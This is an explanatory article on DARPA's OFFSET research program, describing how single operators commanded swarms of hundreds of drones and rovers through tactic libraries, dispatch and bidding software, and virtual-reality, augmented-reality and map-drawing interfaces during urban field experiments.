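# How DARPA's OFFSET program let one person command a swarm of robots

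## Why can one person not simply fly hundreds of robots?

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. Timothy Chung managed the program, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and dealt with robot swarms, large groups of small aircraft and ground robots that a person directs together. DARPA intended the swarms for small infantry units in cities, where high buildings and tight spaces block sight and radio. The program's summary page, DARPA's *OFFSET*, gives the intended swarm size as upwards of 250 robots, and *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) gives the intended area as eight city blocks.

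DARPA initially set a lower target of more than 100 robots per swarm in its launch announcement, *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units* (2016). It also asked for at least 100 tactics, which are named group behaviors, such as surveying a building, that a person can request as a whole. DARPA saw control as the main obstacle. Small robots were getting cheaper and more capable, but US forces had no technology for managing hundreds of them at once, and no quick way to develop and share tactics for them. DARPA planned to build a command interface that used virtual and augmented reality, voice, gesture and touch. It also planned a simulated environment where users could try out tactics as a game, and an exchange where they could share them.

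Two companies led the work. Raytheon BBN headed the team that built CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), and the team included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Northrop Grumman built RISE (Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem). According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), each company had to supply the software, the interfaces and a fleet of hundreds of robots, while smaller firms and research groups contributed individual pieces in short projects called sprints.

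Both teams relied on small commercial robots. CCAST used five models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). The largest was a rover measuring about 43 by 49 centimeters. The team accepted weaker robots so it could afford many of them. Robotics researchers often reserve the word "swarm" for identical robots that follow simple, biologically inspired rules, and OFFSET's mixed fleets do not fit that usage well. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, their account of RISE, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) consider "multi-robot system" more accurate.

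In the nearest precedent, a project Chung also managed, a team of two controlled fifty aircraft at the same time. Taranta and colleagues regard it as a direct predecessor of OFFSET. That team had 25 aircraft per person, while one person with 250 robots would have ten times as many, some of them on the ground.

### The cost of attention

A person steering one aircraft by remote control gives it nearly full attention. Walker and colleagues use a notation from computer science to describe how the operator's work grows with more robots. Steering independent robots by hand is O(n), which means that the work grows in proportion to n, the number of robots, with each new robot adding as much effort as the last.

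Robots are harder to control by hand when they have to work together. Taranta and colleagues give an example from a 2006 paper by Lewis, Wang and Scerri, in which two robots push on the corners of a box. If one gets ahead, the box turns, so the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. This kind of problem can arise far more often in larger groups, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Walker and colleagues therefore estimate that the effort of coordinating a group by hand is "likely O(n²)". That is probably pessimistic for robots spread over a town, since most of them never get in each other's way.

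The usual measure of how many robots one person can handle is fan-out. In 2003 two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it alongside a measure of a robot's autonomy, neglect time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below some acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The formula is:

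fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

After instructing one robot, the operator can attend to others until the first needs attention again, a period called its neglect time. If the neglect time is 60 seconds and each instruction takes 10, the operator can instruct six more robots in that period, for a total of seven. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that there are two ways to raise this number: using robots that tolerate longer neglect, or shortening each interaction.

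With 100 robots and 10 seconds for each, the operator needs 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes, to get through the other 99 before returning to the first. Each robot must manage alone during that time. OFFSET's small aircraft can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on their batteries, according to Brown and Adams, so the operator would reach each aircraft about once per flight, and some would have to land before their turn came. With 250 robots, a full round takes 2,500 seconds, or over 41 minutes, which is about twice the longest flight. The rovers' batteries lasted through even the longest sessions, but a rover is also of little use if it waits 41 minutes for its next instruction.

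Battery life also overstates neglect time, since an aircraft can need help long before its battery runs down. If another robot blocks its path, for example, it has to hover, using up power, while it looks for a new route. The experiments that Taranta and colleagues cite suggest that one person could command a much smaller group of eight to twelve robots at once, depending on the circumstances. At 10 seconds per instruction, that would correspond to a neglect time of 70 to 110 seconds. Without automatic route planning and obstacle avoidance, operators could not supervise more than a few aircraft.

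Researchers have since become more cautious about using fan-out to make predictions. A dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), argues that the older models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up the robot's capabilities with the person's behavior. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behavior that a universal number is impractical.

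In their own experiments, 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, named the color of a drone that had disappeared, and rated their workload. People tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same. The effect was modest and vanished when the change was large, and watching for a missing drone is simpler than commanding a swarm. But robots do drop out of real missions, and the fan-out formula doesn't account for what the operator was doing shortly before.

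### Commanding the group as one

The alternative is to command the robots as a group. The operator sets a goal, and software decides where each robot goes, what route it takes, and how it avoids the others. If a single 10-second command sends fifty robots to work, it takes a fifth of a second of attention per robot. Ideally, the operator's effort doesn't depend on the number of robots at all, which is O(1) in the notation above.

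The fan-out formula fits this arrangement poorly. It assumes that each robot needs its own turn and can be left alone while the operator attends to the next. When one command covers a whole group, a robot has no interaction time of its own to put into the formula. Adding ten more robots to a survey of the town may not add to the operator's work, but a single breakdown can. Walker and colleagues saw several cases in OFFSET where one failure hurt the mission, mostly because it put extra stress on the operator and took up attention. These cases contradict a common claim by swarm developers that the group carries on when individual members fail.

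Leaving a swarm alone for a while can improve its performance, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. In many swarm algorithms each robot adjusts to its neighbors, so the group needs time to settle after a command. If the operator sends a new command too early, the group has to start settling again, and the overall result gets worse. Although an operator tries to limit how long a single robot is neglected, there may be a best time to intervene with a swarm, and it may be later than an anxious operator would choose.

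Walker and colleagues associate neglect benevolence with the early part of an OFFSET mission, when many aircraft were out surveying, and ordinary neglect time with the later part, when the operator often dealt with individual robots. A group of aircraft still taking off was best left alone, while one already in flight or returning could more usefully take a new task.

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) uses two terms for how much a person decides. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot proceed or produce output without a person's decision. It has a human on the loop if it can act without that decision while a person supervises and can change what it does. If a person had to approve every step by every robot, the arithmetic in the previous section would apply again, so a swarm of OFFSET's size has to work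 largely with a human on the loop. The person can supervise constantly, check at intervals, or set limits before the system starts.

### The field experiments

DARPA planned to try all this outdoors roughly every six months, with harder missions each time. After a first indoor trial in New York, the experiments took place at military training sites, mostly mock towns where the Army practices urban combat. Taranta and colleagues give the following dates and aims for the RISE team.

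| Experiment | Date | Place | Aims of the RISE team |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | Fire department training site, New York | Test of the robot software, indoors |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Framework for multiple robots, command interface |
| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Simple surveillance by a swarm; tablet and virtual reality interfaces |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Large-scale networking; gesture-based commands |
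| FX-4 | June 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Better tactics; augmented reality interface |
| FX-5 | none | none | Cancelled because of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | Full-scale swarm, including virtual robots |

The numbering starts at zero and skips the cancelled event, which is why DARPA counts six field experiments.

The town at Fort Campbell is about 305 meters across and has around 45 buildings, including a church, a mosque and an embassy, with power lines, curbs and trees between them. The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, which ran the experiments for DARPA, wrote a scenario for each one. In the FX-6 scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponized contagion somewhere in the town, and friendly forces held the southern end. The swarm had to scout the streets, find the "high-value targets" and their defenses, and then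 secure the targets. The teams could also add simulated robots, which took commands alongside the physical ones.

The organizers represented everything the robots were supposed to find with AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera can easily identify. They put the tags on walls, on roofs, on the ground and inside buildings. A tag could stand for a civilian, an enemy fighter, a bomb, a piece of intelligence or a building's number, and a robot that recognized one looked up its meaning in a table. FX-6 used 1,901 different tags, some of them nested. The outer pattern, legible from farther away, typically gave only a general class such as "person", and the robot had to read the inner one to learn whether that person was hostile. The tags made perception much easier than it would be in a real town. That suited a program about command, but it leaves open how well such cheap robots would recognize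 actual people or bombs.

Some tags, 136 of them at FX-6, had a small computer and a Bluetooth beacon that let them act on the robots. A robot that came within range of a "bomb" might disable it, or the bomb might "neutralize" the robot first. The robots' own weapons and jammers were also Bluetooth emitters, and some targets required several robots with the right combination of equipment at the same time. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) explain in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that a neutralized robot stopped its task and could do nothing more for the mission until a "medic" revived it, though it could still move around the town. CCAST's rovers drove themselves to a medic if the swarm had already found one, and otherwise returned to the launch area, as the aircraft did. At FX-6 the scenario neutralized so many robots so quickly that a person with a Bluetooth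 device had to walk through the launch area as a "mobile medic". For safety, this person waited until many aircraft had landed.

DARPA also made launching difficult by deliberately keeping the launch area small, so that the teams would have to work out how to launch a large swarm. Brown and Adams report that satellite positioning on these robots could be wrong by up to 5 meters, so the CCAST team spaced them 5 meters apart.

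Sessions at FX-6 lasted from 1 to 3.5 hours, many times longer than an aircraft's battery could last, so team members changed batteries by hand during sessions. Safety spotters stood around the town and listened for takeoff announcements on the radio. The RISE team had eight or nine people for this kind of field work, in addition to the four in its main roles.

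## How does one command become the action of many robots?

DARPA divided swarm control into four levels: mission, tactics, primitives and algorithms. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) compares these levels to a sport, in which the mission is the game, tactics are the plays, primitives are the players' behaviors, and algorithms are their skills. The examples in the table follow the definitions by Taranta and colleagues.

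| Level | In sport | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Game | What the people want to achieve | Secure a target somewhere in the town |
| Tactic | Play | What a group of robots does together | Scan an area from above |
| Primitive | Behavior | What one robot does | Move to a point while avoiding threats |
| Algorithm | Skill | How a robot's software reads its sensors and drives its motors | Recognize an object in a video image |

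To scan an area from above, for example, the software divides it into smaller regions and sends aircraft to each. Each trip is a "move-to" primitive, which relies on algorithms that work out the robot's position, plan its path and steer it around obstacles. Tactics can also contain other tactics. A "breach" combines tactics for watching, entering, exploring and securing a building.

The separate levels let people write tactics without touching the robot's own software. Taranta and colleagues found that many tactic developers are not roboticists and prefer to think of a robot as something that can find its own way to a place. In practice the levels overlap somewhat. Move-to is the standard example of a primitive, but Chung also lists "Move To" among the RISE tactics.

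### Playbook and tactical command

The comparison with plays is older than OFFSET. Walker and colleagues name Playbook as an inspiration for parts of I3, the virtual reality interface that SIFT built for CCAST. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and others described Playbook in the 2000s as a method for directing several autonomous machines. Miller also co-wrote the I3 paper.

A play sets a goal and some limits on how to reach it. The operator fills in as many details as the situation calls for, and the software chooses the rest within the limits. A busy operator can just call a play such as "Monitor Target", while one with more time can also specify how the machines should do it. OFFSET's tactics are narrower than plays, but they still let the operator choose how much detail to specify. RISE's developers also drew on Playbook.

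Five years before OFFSET began, *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (Beal, 2012), by a researcher at Raytheon BBN, proposed a similar scheme modeled on military command. A human "officer" would split a swarm into units and order each unit to move, for example to spread out and advance 200 meters. The vehicles would avoid collisions and go back for fuel on their own, and would follow orders only as far as these needs allowed. A vehicle that the officer neglected might achieve little but would not be in danger.

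Beal's method treats the swarm as a continuous mass. An order sets a direction and speed for every point in the space the swarm covers, and each vehicle follows the values for its own position. The order therefore stays valid when some vehicles leave to refuel. Beal demonstrated several such maneuvers with 100 simulated vehicles. CCAST, which BBN later led, instead sent robots to specific points, but its aircraft also flew back on their own when their batteries ran low.

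### A building survey in CCAST

Surveying buildings was one of the most common tactics in CCAST missions. It takes five aircraft: four with forward-facing cameras for the sides of the building and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander could order a survey in as few as two clicks, one to pick the building and one to send the request. Walker and colleagues, Adams and colleagues and Brown and Adams describe what happened next:

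1. I3 sends the request to the dispatcher, CCAST's central software. Unless the commander has changed the settings, I3 uses defaults, such as a height of 10 to 50 meters and a maximum of five robots.
2. The dispatcher looks for robots with the right camera, enough battery and no other task, and picks the ones closest to the building. The model of aircraft makes no difference. If the dispatcher cannot find suitable robots, or if the request contains an error, it notifies the commander through I3.
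3. The dispatcher translates the tactic into instructions for the chosen robots and sends them over a cellular network. It uses a 3D model of the terrain and known obstacles to select points that the robots should be able to reach.
4. Each aircraft takes off, climbs to a random height (between 25 and 50 meters at FX-6) and plans its own path. The planning software tries out randomly branching routes, so different aircraft tend to find different ones.
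5. The aircraft flies to the building above the roofs and treetops. Those that survey the sides then descend, often to about 5 meters, so that their cameras can read the tags on the walls.
6. Each aircraft returns to the spot where it took off, unless it has another building to survey.

The commander could also choose which robots to use. Adams and colleagues describe three ways to specify them. The commander could name individual robots by call sign, give a group label so that every robot with that label accepted the tactic, or leave a "wildcard" in the request, as in the survey above, and let the dispatcher choose. I3 automatically gave the same label to all robots working on the same tactic, so the commander could deal with them as one group.

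The commander could also choose how much detail to specify. For example, in a "coordinated engagement", robots surrounded a point, descended, and tried to neutralize a hazard there. The commander could request the whole sequence or order each step separately. A patrol sent rovers along a route to find and disarm hazards, but the commander could instead set each waypoint and handle each hazard manually.

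### Mission plans and signals

Surveying all 45 or so buildings at Fort Campbell would take about 90 clicks, at two clicks per building. The CCAST team therefore wrote a mission plan for the opening of each mission in advance and tested it in simulation when possible. Once the robots were on and connected, the software matched them to the roles in the plan.

A mission plan is a set of linked tactics. Some begin immediately, some when an earlier tactic finishes, and some wait for a signal from the commander or from software. Most plans opened with surveys of several regions, each started by its own signal. Grouping the surveys by region reduced the risk of aircraft colliding on the way to or from the launch area. Later stages acted on what the swarm had found.

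Walker and colleagues compare the commander in the opening stage to a conductor, who gives cues and watches the plan unfold. But the swarm soon worked through much of the plan, and the commander then had to request more tactics as the situation required.

### Bidding in RISE

In RISE, the operator requested a tactic by drawing a symbol on a map. A server program called PyC2 worked out what the symbol referred to. For instance, it applied a building scan to the nearest building. PyC2 then broke the tactic into primitives and offered them to the robots as jobs. Each robot sent back a bid, a number that reflected its distance from the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors. PyC2 compared the bids and assigned the jobs. If the operator had drawn a loop around certain robots, only those could bid.

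Central software made the final choice in both CCAST's and RISE's systems, even though RISE used bidding. The main difference is that RISE's robots assessed themselves, while CCAST's dispatcher assessed the robots from the data they sent.

Taranta and colleagues explain that the final choice stayed central to make clear which robots would take a job and to limit traffic on a radio network that hundreds of robots shared. But nobody could command the swarm if PyC2 failed. The company Heron Systems built an alternative in which the robots auctioned tasks among themselves, and demonstrated it with RISE at Fort Benning. With this system, a robot without a direct link to the operator could still get tasks through other robots.

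RISE's counterpart to the mission plan was a chain of tactics. By default, a tactic started only after the one before it had succeeded, and if one failed, those that depended on it failed too. The operator could add conditions, for example to run a fallback if a tactic failed. One FX-6 mission began with a chain of nine tactics, three of them timers, that deployed all the available robots. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the area first. A minute later, quadcopters began three more scans, and after another minute rovers set off for two zones in the north.

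### Building a library of tactics

Each team kept its tactics in a library. Chung's briefing, from March 2021, lists 39 entries for CCAST and 39 for RISE. The total of 78 is short of the 100 DARPA originally asked for, and six names appear twice in the RISE list. The entries range from "Cordon Building" and "Breach Building", which resemble plays, to "Stop" and "Hover", which are closer to what a single robot does. At FX-6 the RISE team used 13 different tactics, two of them with simulated sensors. Taranta and colleagues think the team would have needed more tactics if the robots had been better at navigating and avoiding obstacles.

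Outside teams added to the libraries through the sprints. DARPA planned to invite proposals every six months, according to Defense One's *DARPA fast tracks drone swarm tech to fight with combat units*, and Chung counts 35 efforts over five sprints. For the first sprint, DARPA hired five teams, including Lockheed Martin, Carnegie Mellon University and the company SoarTech, to write tactics for isolating a target in a city (DARPA, 2018). Carnegie Mellon and SoarTech returned for the third sprint. At Camp Shelby, they contributed ways to search and map a building and to allocate resources automatically (DARPA, 2020).

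SoarTech's building search shows how such a contribution fitted in. Several rovers searched a floor together and shared their maps, while others stopped at selected places to relay radio messages out of the building. SoarTech wrote only the indoor part, because RISE could already drive the rovers to the building. Another sprint simulated a sensor that does not exist, one that scans through walls. Real aircraft flew around buildings as if scanning them, and software from SoarTech and the Michigan Tech Research Institute supplied simulated floor plans and soldiers inside.

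DARPA also wanted new tactics to reach the robots quickly. Defense One lists the targets that Chung presented in January 2017:

- Create more than 10 tactics per quarter.
- Assess them in a game-like simulation in less than 15 minutes.
- Install them on the robots in less than 24 hours.
- Update tactics during a mission in less than a minute.
- Generate more than three workable courses of action in less than a minute.

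Neither Chung's 2021 briefing nor the teams' main accounts give separate results for each of these targets. The closest evidence comes from RISE. Before PyC2, developers had to write each tactic partly in the operator's interface and partly in the robots' code. Taranta and colleagues report that PyC2 cut the time this took from weeks to hours.

At FX-6, for example, the RISE team decided that aircraft with low batteries should land near a common recovery point. They changed the landing tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than seventy aircraft. This was well within the 24-hour target, but they were modifying an existing tactic in a system they had built, so the example is weak evidence of how fast a soldier could change a tactic during a mission.

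### Who decided what

RISE divided the commander's job between two people. The "swarm commander" made the plan and followed events, and the "swarm operator" turned the plan into tactics and gave the commands. A third person monitored the robots' condition and could help with individual ones. In CCAST, one person directed the swarm.

| Decision | CCAST | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| What to do and where | Commander, partly through the mission plan | Commander and operator |
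| When a stage starts | Commander's signal, or the end of an earlier tactic | Operator, a timer, or the success of an earlier tactic |
| Which robots take part | Dispatcher, unless the commander names them | Server, using the robots' bids; the operator can restrict the choice |
| Which route to take | Each robot | Each robot, sometimes with a path that the server suggests |
| When to return with a low battery | Each robot | Landing tactic |

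People left some decisions involving simulated weapons to the robots. CCAST's rovers could disarm hazards during a patrol without a separate order for each one. Taranta and colleagues describe a robot that interrupts its journey to engage a threat it cannot escape. A wrong decision did no harm outside the exercise. To guard against accidents, the RISE operator could land all aircraft at once through a separate radio channel.

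This arrangement largely amounts to a human on the loop, though that label comes from outside the program. Chung's briefing and the main accounts of I3 and RISE do not use it, and Adams and colleagues call the commander a "human supervisor". Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023) use the term "human-in-the-loop interfaces" in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*. They mean that people need a way to command the swarm before and during a mission, which is broader than having to approve every action.

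### The return to single robots

Group commands worked best early in a mission. Walker and colleagues report that later in the mission, CCAST's commander often went back to directing single robots, sometimes one waypoint at a time, which took more time and added to the workload. One reason was that robots could develop faults without reporting them. The dispatcher still treated such a robot as available, but the commander had seen it fail and preferred to pick working robots by hand.

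A robot could also appear to ignore a command because it was still doing a higher-priority task. SIFT eventually added warning icons above faulty robots and a way to see each robot's list of pending tasks.

Virtual robots caused other problems. The dispatcher could assign a mix of real and simulated aircraft to the same tactic, and the safety spotters then didn't know how many real ones to expect in the air. Some objectives required physical robots, so the commander had to make sure they took part. These problems came from how DARPA and the teams tested the swarm, and a fully physical swarm would not have them.

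Tasks that required an exact position were a more basic problem. To neutralize a hazard in a doorway, for example, the commander had to get a particular robot to a particular spot. Satellite positioning was too inaccurate, and walls and reflections changed the range of the Bluetooth signals unpredictably. A robot that seemed close enough might fail to affect the hazard, or the hazard might neutralize the robot from what looked like a safe distance. Beal had warned in 2012 that the continuous-mass approach did not cover actions such as opening doors or vehicles moving in very tight spaces, the kind of work that the later stages of OFFSET's missions required.

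RISE had similar trouble. Its rovers couldn't position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings on their own, so at FX-6 the team took part mostly in the scouting phase. When a robot failed at a task, another had to take over or the commander had to rethink the plan. At times the operator had no new work to give the swarm, and robots sat idle.

Taranta and colleagues blame hardware errors and insufficient automation, and expect better robots and new tactics to solve the problem. That is plausible for positioning. But some robots in a fleet of hundreds will always break down, especially if they are cheap, so a commander will still need a way to deal with individual robots.

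Walker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own interface, I3. They designed it for group commands, assuming the necessary automation would be ready for the field experiments, but had to add controls for single robots as the program went on. They now think it would be better to design the low-level controls first and build group commands on top of them as the automation matures. They also suggest that when a tactic fails, the interface should offer it again with the previous details filled in, so the commander can correct and resend it.

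## What did the operator see and do?

In CCAST, the commander wore a virtual reality headset and stood over a virtual model of the town. It worked like a sand table, the miniature landscape officers traditionally use to plan a battle, except that the commander could enlarge it, turn it and pull it closer by hand. In RISE, the operator drew commands on a map on a laptop, and a colleague on the ground could follow the robots through an augmented reality headset.

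### The town on a table

SIFT built I3 with the Unity game engine and ran it on the Valve Index, a consumer virtual reality set. The commander held a controller in each hand, using the left to move the model and the right to point at things and give commands. Beacons on tripods tracked the headset and controllers.

The team built the model in layers. They used public elevation data and aerial images for the ground, and the organizers' maps for the outlines of buildings and obstacles. Most of the detail came from photogrammetry, which turns overlapping photographs into a 3D model. The team surveyed each site shortly before the trials, so the model was often only a few days old. At FX-6 they added floor plans, which the commander could see with an "x-ray" tool that cut away part of a building.

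According to Walker and colleagues, I3 showed each robot as a small, unobtrusive figure because SIFT wanted the commander to think mainly about groups. Robots that shared a tactic appeared inside a colored volume that marked the space they occupied. When the commander touched a robot with the right-hand controller, I3 showed its battery level, radio connection, equipment, current tactic and planned route.

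When a robot recognized a tag, I3 placed an icon at the reported position. Hostile tags also got a ring showing how far they could reach. Icons for every tag would have covered the model, so I3 showed hostiles at any distance, showed civilians only close up, and hid tags that only helped with navigation.

To give a command, the operator reached into the model and clicked on a building, robot or hazard, which opened a menu at the operator's hand. The menu first listed the nearby objects, sorted by distance, because the hand could easily touch several at once. A larger menu contained every tactic and its settings. The operator could also draw a line or area in the model to use as a patrol route or search zone. The mission plan appeared above the table as a tree of white disks, with red buttons for the signals.

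Other information moved with the commander. A strip at the top of the view showed the number of robots and urgent alerts. If the commander wore an extra tracker on the chest, a panel on the left listed the current tactics, each with a control to stop it, and a panel on the right listed the hazards.

### Why virtual reality?

Virtual reality was part of the plan early on. Route Fifty's *Controlling drone swarms with VR* (2018) described Raytheon BBN's interface about six months after DARPA selected the two lead companies.

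Walker and colleagues chose it mainly because a flat map shows height badly. On a map, for example, five aircraft surveying a building all appear crowded around the same rectangle. A 3D model also makes it easier to see how much space a group takes up, and the commander can view the scene from different sides or distances.

The headset had a narrower field of view and a lower resolution than the human eye. The closer the commander leaned in to deal with one robot, the less of the town the commander could see. This mattered most late in a mission, when single robots needed the most attention. When the viewpoint changed, a smooth automatic move could make the commander uneasy, while an instant jump was disorienting and slowed the commander down. The team saved some viewpoints in advance but found them of limited use.

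The equipment did not suit the outdoors either. At two field experiments the team worked in an open pavilion, where gusts of wind shook the tracking beacons. Many events took place outside the hardware's operating temperature range, in weather that was either below freezing or very hot and humid. Even so, I3 worked in a surprising range of places, including the back of a minivan.

### What SIFT removed

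The first version of I3 placed the table in a virtual control room. Large displays on the walls listed the robots and the tags they had found. The designers also imagined cabinets that the commander could pull maps from.

The virtual room made the interface harder to use. People leaned awkwardly over the table because it looked solid, although they could have walked through it. Text on the walls had to be very large to be legible. The commander had to operate the displays with a virtual laser pointer, and small hand movements threw off its aim. Some displays could end up behind the commander. SIFT kept the table, removed the room, and moved the information onto the model or onto panels that followed the commander's body.

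The menus were at first in fixed positions, but the team noticed that commanders kept looking back and forth between the menu and the place they wanted to act on. SIFT also tried a menu above the left wrist, which was limited and awkward, before settling on one that opened at the right hand.

I3 could show live video from several robots in windows that floated above the robots or stayed with the controller. But these flat windows covered the model, and Walker and colleagues list video and large blocks of text among the things they found hard to show without losing the benefits of virtual reality.

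### More tactics per shift

At FX-6, one commander controlled up to 226 robots through I3. Walker and colleagues consider the number of robots actually working more important. On average, more robots had a task at FX-6 than at FX-3 or FX-4, and the commander got them working sooner into a shift. The number of tactics rose from 33 per shift at FX-4 to 147 at FX-6. The team thinks the most likely explanation is that it had improved the mission plan display and the menu at the commander's hand.

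Longer shifts explain only some of the increase. Williamson and colleagues report that shifts lasted two and a half hours at FX-4 and grew from one and a half hours to three and a half at FX-6. Even if every shift at FX-6 had lasted three and a half hours, 147 tactics would come to 42 per hour, compared with 13 at FX-4.

The swarm was also larger, its software was better, and FX-6 went on for longer, which gave the team more time to practice and fix problems. The count of tactics is also ambiguous, because one tactic can send five aircraft to survey a building or one rover to a single point. Some of the additional tactics may therefore reflect the return to single robots late in a mission.

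The number of working robots has similar problems. Some robots without a task had broken down unnoticed, and the commander kept others in reserve on purpose. The data also include pauses for weather and safety. Walker and colleagues argue that such interruptions were about equally common at each experiment, so the trend is still informative. That seems reasonable, and the figures are good evidence that CCAST as a whole got better at putting robots to work. They are much weaker evidence that virtual reality was the reason, because nobody tried a different interface on the same missions with the same robots.

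### Drawing commands on a map

RISE's main interface was a 3D map on an ordinary screen. At FX-6 the operator used it with a mouse from a rooftop overlooking the town. Each tactic had its own symbol. A circle meant a scan from above, a right arrow meant following a route, and a down arrow meant a safe landing.

When the operator drew a symbol for a tactic, the software replaced it with an icon at the center of the drawing. Clicking the icon opened a window with settings such as height or number of robots. The icon was black while the tactic was waiting to run, blue while it ran, green if it succeeded, and red if it failed. The operator could drag an icon to another place or scribble over it to cancel the tactic. The operator could also draw a line between two icons to chain their tactics, or draw a loop to select particular robots.

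The operator also drew the places that tactics referred to, such as routes, search areas and no-go zones. The opening sequence of nine tactics at FX-6 needed 14 of these drawings. Some were no-go zones that the operator had to draw around the town's trees because the map didn't show them.

Taranta and colleagues preferred symbols to menus partly because they leave more of the screen free. Developers can also add a tactic without rearranging any buttons. The software recognizes a symbol by comparing it with stored examples. If a new tactic has no example yet, the software prompts the user to draw one.

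The map used color to show which places the swarm had seen and how recently. Places that no robot had seen were dark brown. They took on their normal colors when a camera passed over them, then faded to magenta over 20 minutes as the information got old. At FX-6, the commander used this display to decide where to send robots next.

At FX-4, the RISE team had up to 80 robots available but could task only small numbers at a time because of radio problems. The robots found nearly 20 percent of the objects in the town, which DARPA had expected. At FX-6, with a better radio network, 60 robots were normally active and around 100 were active during stress tests. In one session they found more than 600 objects in the first 20 minutes. Taranta and colleagues reported a peak of 174 robots at the end of the event. The operator could handle the interface at both events, so the improvement probably came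 more from the radios and the number of robots than from the drawing.

About 15 visitors tried RISE's interfaces at FX-4 and about 30 at FX-6, many of them military personnel. They liked how quickly they could see the state of a mission, but many had trouble with the hand-drawn symbols. The software had learned from the main operator's drawings and often misread other people's, and visitors commonly asked for a button instead. Some also struggled to remember the symbols, partly, according to Taranta and colleagues, because the engineer who programmed a feature usually chose its symbol.

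Williamson and colleagues expect the recognition problem to disappear once each operator has supplied examples. They may be right, since the main operator had little difficulty. But in earlier tests, the same method identified 95 percent of flat drawings with only two stored examples per symbol, none of them from the people drawing. The visitors' experience suggests that such results don't carry over easily to the field. The researchers collected comments but did not measure errors or the time per command, so it's hard to say how large the problem was.

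### Augmented reality on the ground

The RISE team also adapted its interface to the HoloLens 2, a headset that adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world. The wearer saw markers over the robots, even robots hidden behind buildings. To line up the virtual town with the real one, the headset took a starting position from a phone, and the wearer corrected it with hand movements.

To send robots to a building, the wearer could either draw the tactic's symbol in the air with a finger or select the building with a pinch and say the tactic's name. A virtual tablet on the left hand showed the map from above, and a voice command brought up a small 3D model of the whole mission.

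At FX-4, the headset was connected by a network cable and only received information. At FX-6, its wearer carried a radio, walked around the town and commanded robots. In one case, the wearer saw on the virtual tablet that the swarm had barely covered a building, and drew an S over the building to have idle robots scan it. In another test, the operator on the roof drew a route, and the wearer saw it as a line along the real road.

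Drawing in the air was less reliable than drawing on a screen because there was no surface to touch. People who gestured while talking could trigger commands by accident. If a symbol did not land on a building, the software placed the tactic at the wearer's position. "I drew at the wrong location," one user said. "Now there's a tactic at my feet." Bright sun made some icons hard to see. Williamson and colleagues tested only tactics that applied to buildings, so the trials don't show how well the headset would work for commands on open ground.

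### Coloring in the map

A group at Northwestern University worked with Raytheon BBN on an interface that needs no list of tactics. The user colors areas of a map blue to attract robots and green to keep them away. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version, and *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a later one.

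The software turns the drawing into a grid of numbers and sends it to every robot. If the user has drawn in both colors, blue areas get a value of 1, green areas 0 and the rest 0.5. The robots then try to divide their time in proportion to these values, so the swarm should spend twice as long in an area with twice the value of another of the same size.

To compare the drawing with the robots' movements, the software breaks both down into simple wave patterns, from broad to fine. Apart from a constant factor, the mismatch is:

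mismatch = Σ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is the strength of pattern k in the drawing, and cₖ is its strength in a map of where the robots spend their time, averaged over all robots. The weight Λₖ makes broad patterns count more than fine ones. Each robot plans its own movements to reduce the sum, and separate software steers it around obstacles.

Because cₖ is an average, the user can give the same command to any number of robots. The robots exchange their values by radio, and one that loses contact tries to cover the whole drawing alone. Unlike CCAST and RISE, the interface doesn't need central software to assign areas to robots, and in this respect it resembles Beal's continuous-mass method.

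Meyer and colleagues gave the same drawing to groups of 10, 25 and 50 simulated rovers, and all three groups matched it closely after about 20 minutes. In another simulation, they disabled every robot in one of two target areas, and some robots from the other area moved in without a new command. However, larger swarms found more tags.

The test with physical robots, at FX-3, was much smaller. It started with four rovers, and two dropped out during the trial because of hardware problems. The other two adjusted their routes and kept covering the areas the user had marked. This supports the claim that the method tolerates failures, but the evidence for large swarms comes from simulation.

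For that trial, the user drew on a tablet that varied the friction under the fingertip, so that buildings felt different from open ground. This could let a soldier mark an area without looking down. The researchers wanted to find out how much attention this takes while the user is doing something else, but left that to later work. *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (2022) uses a similar touchscreen interface in a game where players direct one swarm to capture members of another.

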